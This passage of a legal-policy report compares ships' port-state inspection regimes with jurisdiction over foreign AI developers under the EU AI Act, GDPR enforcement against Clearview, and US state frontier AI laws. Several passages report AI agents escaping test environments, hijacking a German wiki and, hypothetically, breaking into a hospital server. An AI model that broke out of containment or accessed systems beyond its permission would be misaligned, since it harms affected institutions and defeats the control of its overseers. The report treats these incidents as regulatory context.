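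Ships that repeatedly fail inspections can lose access to every port in the region. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)271* sets out a proposed EU rule that would ban a ship after a third detention within 24 months, even if its flag had a high or medium rating. Later bans last longer. Of the 45 bans the Paris states imposed from 2023 to 2025, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 were for failing to turn up at the agreed repair yard, and one was for sailing while under detention. Ships flying Panama's flag received the most bans, with seven.

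### Standards for ships whose states signed nothing

Treaties bind only the states that join them. The principle of "no more favorable treatment" is meant to stop shipowners from avoiding a safety treaty by registering in a state that has not joined. Under this principle, a port state that has joined applies the treaty's standards to every foreign ship that calls at its ports, including ships registered in states that have not. Maritime Cyprus' *IMO* (2026) relays the International Maritime Organization's explanation that many of its conventions provide for inspections of foreign ships in port, as a "second line of defence" behind the flag state.

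The Maritime Labour Convention sets minimum working conditions for sailors. When a ship whose flag state has never joined the convention calls at Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors apply its standards anyway, because the Netherlands is a party. The flag state takes on no new duty, but the ship's owner must meet the standards to do business in Rotterdam. The Netherlands can require this because the port is in its territory, and states have wide freedom to set the terms on which foreign ships may enter their ports.

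Whether the principle affects a ship in practice depends on which ports the ship uses. A ship that trades only between states outside the convention never faces an inspector who applies the principle. The same is true of a ship that calls only at ports in states that have signed the convention but don't inspect.

### How a flag becomes white, grey or black

Each year the Paris MoU ranks flags by their detentions over the previous three years, leaving out any flag with fewer than 30 inspections. It treats a detention rate of 7% as the yardstick and allows for chance with two limits:

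black-to-grey limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

grey-to-white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

Here N is the number of inspections, p is 0.07 and z is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% certainty. A flag is black if it has more detentions than the upper limit, white if it has fewer than the lower limit, and grey otherwise.

Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. A 7% detention rate would have meant about 401 detentions, and the formula sets the grey zone between 369 and 433. Panama had 338, so its flag is white. South Korea had nine detentions in 219 inspections, which puts it just inside the grey zone, even though its detention rate was 4.1% and Panama's was 5.9%. A white flag means the Paris MoU has enough data to be confident that the rate is below 7%, so a white flag can have a higher rate than a grey flag with fewer inspections.

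The color matters to owners because a ship can qualify as low risk only if its flag is white and its flag state has undergone an IMO audit. When a registry loses its white status, its customers therefore face more inspections, even if their ships are in good order. This gives a flag state that depends on registration fees a commercial reason to remove dangerous ships from its registry.

Panama seems to have responded to this pressure. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”* recounts that its flag spent several years on the grey list, while critics accused it of sheltering substandard ships and tankers that evaded sanctions. The government purged the register. According to Lloyd's List, it also imposed age limits after finding that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers older than 15 years accounted for more than 70% of detentions between 2023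 and mid-2025, and the fleet shrank by 1.9%. Panama returned to the white list in July 2026.

Panama Ship Registry's *Panama Returns to the Paris MoU White List Through Stronger Maritime Governance* (2026) attributes the return to a sustained compliance strategy. The timing supports only part of this claim. Panama's detention rate was 5.2% in 2024 and 5.4% in 2025, both below its three-year average of 5.9%, so the rate in 2023 must have been higher. Most of the improvement had therefore come by 2024, before the age limits could have had much effect.

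### Private inspectors and insurers

Port inspectors spend much of their time checking other inspectors' work. Flag states authorize classification societies, such as Norway's DNV and Britain's Lloyd's Register, to survey ships and issue the certificates that treaties require. But the shipowner chooses and pays the society, so a society that fails too many ships may lose customers to a more lenient one.

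The Paris MoU counters this by also ranking the societies, counting only detentions for defects that a society should have caught. From 2023 to 2025, DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections. Societies too small for the report to list separately together had 35 in 342, or about 10%. An owner who hires one of them can expect more attention from port inspectors, which reduces the benefit of an easy certificate. Even so, in 2025 inspectors attributed more serious defects to some societies than in earlier years.

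Insurers can make a ship's defects expensive before the ship reaches port. Most large merchant ships get their liability insurance from P&I clubs, mutual associations in which shipowners cover one another's claims for oil spills, injuries and wrecks. The clubs normally require a ship to keep its classification, and EU ports require proof of insurance. An owner who leaves a reputable classification society may lose the insurance and then access to the ports. The clubs don't need to inspect every ship themselves, because they can rely on the societies' surveys and the public record of port inspections.

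### Whether open registries are less safe

Detention rates in the Paris MoU's figures for 2023 to 2025 varied much more among open registries than between open registries as a whole and traditional ones. The rates in this table are calculated from the MoU's counts of inspections and detentions.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
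| Bahamas (open) | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Malta (open) | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands (open) | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Liberia (open) | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama (open) | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros (open) | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon (open) | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

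Among 69 flags, the Bahamas ranks 15th, Malta 16th, the Marshall Islands 21st, Liberia 29th and Panama 36th. The Bahamas does slightly better than Greece, whose owners control the world's largest fleet. But Liberia and Panama had detention rates above the regional average in 2025, and most of the ten flags on the black list belong to open registries. Which open registry a ship uses is therefore a much better guide to its safety than whether its registry is open.

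These figures are imperfect evidence of safety. Inspectors visit high-risk ships more often, so a flag's worst ships weigh heavily in its total, which probably exaggerates the gap between good and bad flags. The ranking also doesn't adjust for ship type. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections and container ships in 2.0%, so a flag with many small cargo ships will look worse even if it supervises them well. Age has a similar effect. allAfrica's *Liberia Retains Crown As World's Largest Shipping Registry* reports that about a quarter of newly built ships sail under Liberia's flag, which should improve its record regardless of what its inspectors do.

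Detention figures also don't measure accidents. The Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific equivalent, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. WorldPorts' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that the MoU considers its success proved by a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate. The correlation is encouraging, but better navigation equipment and newer ships could have reduced both rates. Isolating the effect of inspections would require comparing similar ships that were inspected more and less often.

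Shipowners defend the large open registries with a broader scorecard. Their trade association, the International Chamber of Shipping, rates flags on 19 criteria, and Container News' *ICS releases 2025–2026 Flag State Performance Table* reports that the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama each have at most one negative mark. This is weaker evidence than the detention records because a state can meet some of the criteria by ratifying certain treaties, without inspecting any ships, and because the association's members are the registries' customers.

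The International Transport Workers' Federation has campaigned since 1948 against flags of convenience, which it defines as flags flown by ships whose real owners are in another country. A Greek owner, for example, may register a ship in Liberia and hire Filipino sailors. The federation argues that this lets the owner avoid Greek wages, taxes and unions. If the owner stops paying, the crew may have a claim only against a company that owns nothing but the ship. The registries answer that their ships meet international standards and that owners would struggle to compete if they had to hire at home.

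The detention records suggest that the best open registries do well on safety, but they do not address the federation's complaint about wages. A ship can pass every inspection while its crew earns far less than sailors from the owner's country would. In an inspection campaign on wages and contracts in late 2024, the Paris states inspected 3,863 ships and detained only 30 over these matters. The Paris MoU considered this a good result, but its inspectors checked whether crews had proper contracts and received the pay they were due, not whether the pay was high. Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance* says that little has changed for ordinary seafarers in decades.

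### Ships that stay away from strict ports

Western governments capped the price of Russian crude oil at the end of 2022 and barred their insurers and shipping firms from handling cargoes sold above the cap. Many owners did without those firms. They bought old tankers, found other insurance or none, and carried the oil to buyers who did not ask about it. These ships joined a shadow fleet already carrying Iranian and Venezuelan oil. The maritime data company Windward put the fleet at more than 2,100 vessels in early 2026, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

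Some of these ships have a valid registration from a state that does little vetting. Gabon authorized a company in the United Arab Emirates to run its registry in 2018, and by 2024 the shadow fleet had made the registry the world's fastest-growing by tonnage. Large registries contributed to this growth by removing suspect tankers, which then needed a new flag. Panama's removals may have made its own fleet safer while sending some of the worst ships to registries that supervise them less.

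Other ships have no real registration. Riviera reports that Windward found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in the first quarter of 2026 and identified 20 fraudulent registries. The IMO's legal committee counted 529 ships under false flags in a year. A false flag is legally risky for the owner, because any state can board a ship without a nationality. A genuine certificate from a state that doesn't supervise its ships is much safer.

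Port inspection does little about either kind of ship. The Paris MoU's chairman and secretary-general warn that such ships may pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and so fall outside the inspection system. The detention figures may therefore be misleading. Only 2.7% of oil tanker inspections in 2025 led to detention, well below the average, but that figure excludes tankers that avoid European ports.

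The IMO approved guidelines on ship registration in April 2026 that ask registries to verify documents, keep accurate ownership records and supervise their own procedures better. Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations* notes that no binding international framework governs registration. The voluntary guidelines should help an honest registry detect forged papers, but they give a registry that profits from the shadow fleet no reason to change. The Paris states agreed in May to develop guidance for inspectors on fraudulent certificates, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris tackles fraudulent certificates*, but inspectors can use it only on ships that enter port.

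### Looking behind the flag

A state that distrusts flags can ask who owns or controls a ship instead. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several governments closed their ports to Russian shipping and had to decide which ships were Russian. Raina compares their rules. Britain's ban covered ships owned, controlled, chartered or operated by people connected with Russia, whatever flag the ships flew. The United States' ban covered ships with Russian owners or operators, and Canada's included ships used or chartered for Russia's benefit. The European Union's ban applied to ships flying the Russian flag and to ships that had given it up after February 24, 2022.

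Suppose a Russian company owned a tanker that had flown Liberia's flag since 2015. Britain would turn it away under these rules, but the EU's flag ban would not apply. If the ship had switched from Russia's flag to Liberia's in March 2022, both would refuse it. The EU's rule is easier to apply because a port can look up a ship's past flags, but an owner could avoid it by changing flags early. Britain's ownership test is harder to evade, but port staff have to trace owners through holding companies. Raina points out that port operators risk a penalty if they admit a banned ship and a lawsuit if they turn away a lawful one.

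Raina thinks these bans conflict with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's view that registration settles a ship's nationality, and argues that the tribunal is wrong. The law of naval warfare already lets a state at war treat a ship as the enemy's based on who owns or charters it, and Raina would extend this to peacetime. The bans on entering ports probably don't need this argument, since a state can close its ports to a ship based on who owns it without denying that the ship is Liberian. Canada's ban also covered passage, which is harder to justify because the law of the sea generally gives foreign ships a right to pass through coastal waters.

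### Ports and networks

A state where an AI developer has customers is somewhat like a port state. It can set the same safety conditions for every developer that wants to sell there, including those whose home state has no AI law, much as port states do under the "no more favorable treatment" principle. Several such states could also share inspection results, check developers with poor records more often, and look through a subsidiary to the company that controls it. Cloud providers and payment companies could play part of the insurers' role by refusing to serve a developer without a recognized certificate.

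A ship is in one place at a time, so while a port such as Rotterdam detains it, the owner loses the ship's earnings worldwide. In the notation of the first chapter, the penalty F can be as large as that loss. When a state blocks an AI model, F is usually no more than the developer's earnings in that state, because copies of the model continue to serve customers elsewhere.

A ship must also keep returning to port, where inspectors can check it again, but a model's weights may need to cross a border only once. Customs officers can't reliably recognize weights in an encrypted file and turn them away as they could a shipload of machinery. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy and run it at home, and blocking the developer's website afterward doesn't remove the copies. If the model stays on the developer's servers, some users can still get around a national block by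 routing their traffic through another country.

Inspecting a model over a network is also weaker than inspecting a ship in port. A port inspector can open the fire doors of the ship that is about to sail. An official who tests a model from outside sees its answers but not the training runs or the safeguards inside the laboratory, and the developer can change the model the next day. A state could require access to records and staff as a condition of sale, which would make the check more like boarding a ship. It would still have to decide what to check for, because port inspectors apply technical standards that governments negotiated over decades, and no comparable treaty exists for frontier AI.

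Market rules would probably miss some developers, much as port inspections miss the shadow fleet. A container line will repair its ships to keep using Rotterdam, but a shadow tanker can operate as long as some refinery will take its oil. Likewise, a developer that earns most of its money from businesses in rich countries has good reason to accept those countries' conditions, but one that gives its model away or sells mainly elsewhere has much less.

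## The European Union: market access and the authorized representative

Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, so the European Union regulates them mainly because they have customers there. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the 27 member states. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to fine companies that break these conditions and to restrict their models.

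### When a foreign developer comes under the Act

Article 2 (amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*) applies the Act to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not users pay. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a download or access over the internet is enough. A Californian developer with no European office therefore comes under the Act when it lets its first business customer in Lisbon send queries to its model, regardless of where it trained the model or where the servers are.

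The Act also covers a foreign company's AI system, meaning a finished product built on a model, if anyone uses the system's output in the EU. A recruitment firm in Mumbai that ranks job applicants for a German employer would probably be covered, even if it never offered its software in Europe. This rule is close to an effects test, but it doesn't extend to general-purpose models, for which the duties still depend on the model reaching the EU market.

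### Models that a developer keeps to itself

A model can do damage before anyone sells it, as happened in the Medicare breach in Australia. Developers also use unreleased models for their own work, such as writing software or training successors. The market link is weakest for these models, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

The European Commission interprets the Act as covering some internal use. Its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counts a model as on the market if the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are excepted if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

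The EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover every frontier model that a company uses internally, because it counts a system as put into service for a company's own use only if that use is in the Union. If a San Francisco company lets only its San Francisco engineers use a model, it does not seem to have placed anything on the European market or put anything into service there. The Commission would have a much stronger case for applying the Act if the company's Dublin office also used the model. Whether the Act applies could then depend on which employees can use the model, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

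The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap. They treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, which gives it general abilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, and the provider must assess and reduce its systemic risks throughout. Suppose a developer releases a model in Europe in March, then trains it further as an agent in June, and the agent breaks into a hospital's server in Milan. On the Commission's reading, the agent is a version of a model already on the market, so the duties apply to the June training.

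If the agent came from a new pre-training run, it would be a new model, and the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply. The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes running an agent with a live internet connection. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in fits that definition poorly.

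The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer could therefore challenge the Commission's reading. But OpenAI reported to the Commission that its agents had hijacked the German wiki, which suggests that a large developer may prefer reporting an incident to arguing about the Act's scope.

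### The duties of ordinary and high-risk models

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives all providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must document how they trained and tested the model, so they can give regulators this information on request, and supply separate documentation to companies that build products on it. They must also have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider could do all of this without making its model any safer, although good documentation may help a regulator find a problem.

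Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

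These duties require more than paperwork, so a developer that found its agents breaking out of their test environment could not comply just by describing the problem. But the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and much depends on how strictly the Commission judges a developer's precautions. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

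The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which puts it just over the threshold. The provider should make its own estimate before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before its training is finished, if the developer intends to sell it in Europe.

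A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties. The European Commission will not accept planned safeguards as grounds for exemption, because the underlying risks remain and the provider must keep managing them. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

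Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights and certain other information. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. If it did, a frontier developer could avoid scrutiny by publishing a model's weights, which would also make the model nearly impossible to withdraw.

A provider that placed a model on the market before August 2, 2025, has longer to comply, until August 2, 2027.

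### What the Commission can do and what it has done

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider, and can evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission may then request that the provider comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding.

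The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can do so for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation. Consider a hypothetical, purely commercial developer with €40 billion in revenue and compliance costs of €200 million. Its maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, so it would comply once the chance of paying the full fine exceeded one in six, provided that leaving Europe would cost it more than €200 million. Leaving probably would cost a developer with a large European business far more than that.

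EU officials can require access to a model as a condition of selling it in Europe, and fine a developer that refuses, without entering a laboratory in San Francisco. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can also inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems within its exclusive competence. These powers are most useful where the provider has a European office.

Engineers and contractors at AI companies can also report problems to the AI Office anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the office about its provider. However, Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says that the general complaints tool does not cover breaches of the duties for general-purpose models. A hospital attacked by an AI agent could not use the tool to complain that the developer had neglected Article 55,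 though the hospital could still write to the Commission directly. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office. The panel can alert the office to a dangerous model.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq dates the first requests to August 29, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives August 24. Mätzler's date is probably better, since he founded a firm that represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office. The Commission sent one set of requests, about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, to developers of some of the most advanced models, but it has not named those developers. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that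 had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks.

By mid-September the Commission was linking its requests to the summer's incidents, in which models had escaped from their test environments. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on September 11 that it was "high time" for providers "to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also warned that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case, though he did not announce a recall. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, so that it relies less on what companies tell it.

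The information requests appear to be the only formal steps under these powers made public by early December 2026. The Commission had announced no evaluation, binding commitment, market restriction or fine for a general-purpose model. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't use the stronger powers. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more.

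Other EU laws suggest how much influence the Commission can have over a company with a large European business. In July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms. etailment reported that Google changed its search results in September so that they no longer favored its other services. Google has offices, advertisers and a great deal of revenue in Europe, so it would have been hard for the company to ignore the fine.

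### Clearview AI and fines with nobody to pay them

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has much less to lose in Europe. It collects photographs of people's faces, including Europeans', from the public internet and turns them into a searchable database. Its customers are mostly police and security agencies, which upload a picture to find other images of the same person. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU.

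The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers some companies of this kind anyway. It applies to foreign companies whose use of personal data relates to monitoring people's behavior in the EU, even if they sell nothing there. On this basis, the Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was obeying the earlier order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total nearly €96 million.

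None of these regulators appears to have collected anything. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, and in practice it seems to have been right. In the first chapter's notation, the penalty F and the loss L from leaving were both close to zero, and larger fines would have changed neither. The Dutch regulator said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, which might give it some power to enforce against a director who traveled to the Netherlands, as the *Lotus*'s officer traveled to Constantinople.

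Britain, whose privacy law keeps most of the EU's rules, has spent years in court over whether its regulator could fine Clearview. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal ruled in its favor in October 2023. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal accepted that British privacy law could reach abroad to cover Clearview's conduct, but held that the subject matter fell outside the law because Clearview's foreign customers were using its service for policing and national security.

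The Upper Tribunal reversed that result on October 6, 2025, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. It interpreted monitoring broadly, holding that a company can monitor behavior by automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, even if no employee is watching anyone. The law also covers a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by somebody else, such as a police force that uses its database. The tribunal rejected the argument that Clearview was exempt because it served foreign governments.

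This was a strong ruling for regulators who want to apply their laws abroad, and John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, said it would give people in Britain greater confidence that his office could act for them. But the judges decided only that the Commissioner had jurisdiction, and they sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider Clearview's other objections to the fine and the notice. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that Clearview obtained permission in December to take the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal. Even if the Commissioner wins there, he may still have trouble collecting the fine from a company with nothing in Britain.

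A frontier developer with millions of European users has far more to lose than Clearview, and the authorities might be able to seize money owed to it in Europe. Clearview is a closer comparison for a developer that publishes its weights for free or earns its money outside Europe. The AI Act would impose duties on such a developer if it supplied a model in Europe in the course of business, but the Commission might find no assets there to seize.

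### What a representative is answerable for

The AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorized representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The same exception applies to open-source models, whose developers need no representative unless the model has systemic risk. Friedl (2025) points out that EU laws on privacy, online platforms and medical devices already have similar requirements.

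Under Article 54, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative's mandate must empower it to check that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its duties, including those in Article 55. The representative must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. If the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must supply the information needed to show compliance and cooperate with any action concerning the model. Regulators may deal with the representative in addition to, or instead of, the provider.

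The representative must also end the mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, and immediately tell the AI Office why. This could alert the AI Office to problems it might otherwise discover only later, such as a developer skipping the safety tests described in its documentation.

But a representative is in a weak position to judge safety. It normally sees what the provider chooses to show it, and Article 54 gives it no power to stop a training run or delay a release. Checking compliance with Article 55 would require experts who can judge the quality of tests for dangerous capabilities, and a law firm acting as representative may have none. The provider chooses and pays the representative, much as a shipowner chooses a classification society, so a representative that resigns readily may struggle to find customers. A large developer could also appoint its own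 European subsidiary, which would know more about the company but be less independent.

In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the English High Court considered whether a representative could be liable in place of the foreign company. A man had objected to his profile in a database that banks and others use to check for links to financial crime. An American company, World Compliance, controlled the database, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, part of the same corporate group, was its representative under the GDPR. The man sued the representative over the American company's alleged breaches.

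His best argument came from the GDPR's introductory text, which says that a representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the foreign company breaks the rules. Mrs Justice Collins Rice dismissed the claim, reasoning that if legislators had intended such an important liability, they would have stated it clearly in the GDPR's binding articles. Representatives can be liable for failing to perform their own duties, such as keeping records and giving information to the regulator, but not for what the foreign company does with personal data.

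The judgment doesn't bind EU courts and concerned a different law, but its reasoning fits the AI Act well. Article 54 assigns tasks to the representative and does not make it liable for harm the model causes. This also makes practical sense, because a small firm in Vienna could not pay for the damage from a major cyberattack by an American developer's AI agent. If representatives had to insure against such an attack, few firms would take the job.

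The rules on fines also support the narrower reading. Article 99 allows fines for representatives of companies that provide high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes some hiring and medical tools. It cites Article 22, which governs those representatives, but not Article 54. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, allows fines for providers. A representative under Article 54 therefore seems to face no fine under the Act even if it checks nothing, although it might be liable under its contract or national law.

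The representative is useful mainly because it gives the AI Office a source of documents in Europe and an occasional warning, but it does not guarantee the model's safety. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* finds a similar purpose in the Act's introductory text on high-risk systems, which stresses having a person in the EU who can give authorities the information they need. If a representative resigned, the developer would need another before placing a new model on the market. Article 54 does not automatically remove the developer's existing models, so the Commission would have to act against them separately.

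### Basing duties on foreseeable harm

A law could apply wherever the harm happens instead of depending on market access. When the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) proposed in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that it should reach companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. The proposal came out of an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened.

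Such a clause would cover models that are not on sale in Britain. Because it depends on what a system could do, it might also apply before any damage occurs, when the developer can still disconnect an agent or delay a training run. The AI Act's market test does not cover some of that period.

Such a clause risks overreach. If every country passed one, developers would face the conflicting rules described in the first chapter, and a developer's home state might resent foreign control over an important industry and retaliate.

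Caputo and colleagues respond by treating the clause as a backstop. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. If an American regulator had examined a model properly, Britain would not need to repeat the work. Caputo and colleagues recognize that no country can create such a system alone. The words "substantial" and "foreseeable" are also meant to keep the clause narrow.

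Competition law offers some support for this reply. In 2017, in a case about the chipmaker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can cover conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in Europe. Courts have therefore used a similar test without giving the EU authority over every business deal in the world. But a cartel usually affects particular products and markets, while a general-purpose agent might do almost anything. Its developer can foresee that it may cause some harm in Britain without knowing what harm or to whom. "Foreseeable" would then exclude very little, and courts would have to rely on "substantial" to limit the law's reach.

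The backstop also works best when other countries regulate well. If a developer's home state had no credible regulator, Britain would have no assurance to rely on and would have to either supervise the company itself or wait for an emergency. The proposal is gentler on developers who publish their weights, offering them free evaluations and safety certificates in return for taking part.

An effects clause would be most useful against a developer that already has British customers. It could extend the company's duties to an unreleased model, and the company's British business would give the government a way to enforce them. Against a developer with no customers, staff or property in Britain, the government would face the same difficulty the Information Commissioner has with Clearview.

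## US states: doing business and registering as the link

Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier developers, so some states have written their own. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. About a fifth of Americans live in these three states, so a developer would lose many customers by avoiding them. OpenAI and several of its rivals are also based in California. New York and Illinois have to rely more on developers doing business there, and both will require large developers to register.

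### One template, three laws

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, and legislators narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They dropped independent audits planned from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, with changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July with much of the same text, plus the audits that California had dropped.

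All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training. By the rule of thumb in the previous chapter, a model with one trillion parameters would pass the 10^26 threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, but most duties fall on large ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue includes that of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner, so a rich company cannot avoid these duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary. The threshold does not cover a laboratory that has raised $10 billion from investors but sells nothing yet. Such a laboratory must still report critical incidents, but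 the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits a year later |
| Tie to the state | Not stated in the definitions or duties | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly there | Stated only for the register |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
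| Register | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these civil penalties. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, while California lets certain employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Illinois also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously within the company. New York's act has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That is a serious omission, because an engineer may be the only person who knows that the company skipped a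 test.

### What a developer has to do

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades human control.

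With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators in them. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. The state laws explicitly cover internal use, while the EU's AI Act is hard to apply to models a company keeps to itself because it depends on whether a model is placed on the market.

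None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk. But under California's penalty provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer can be liable for failing to follow its own framework. If the framework promises to keep agents off the internet during dangerous tests, the developer breaks the law by leaving them connected. The developer chooses the content of this duty. A vague framework is harder to violate, and a developer can weaken a strict one if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

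California's and New York's frameworks differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires a detailed description of how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general may therefore have a somewhat better case against a developer that publishes generalities.

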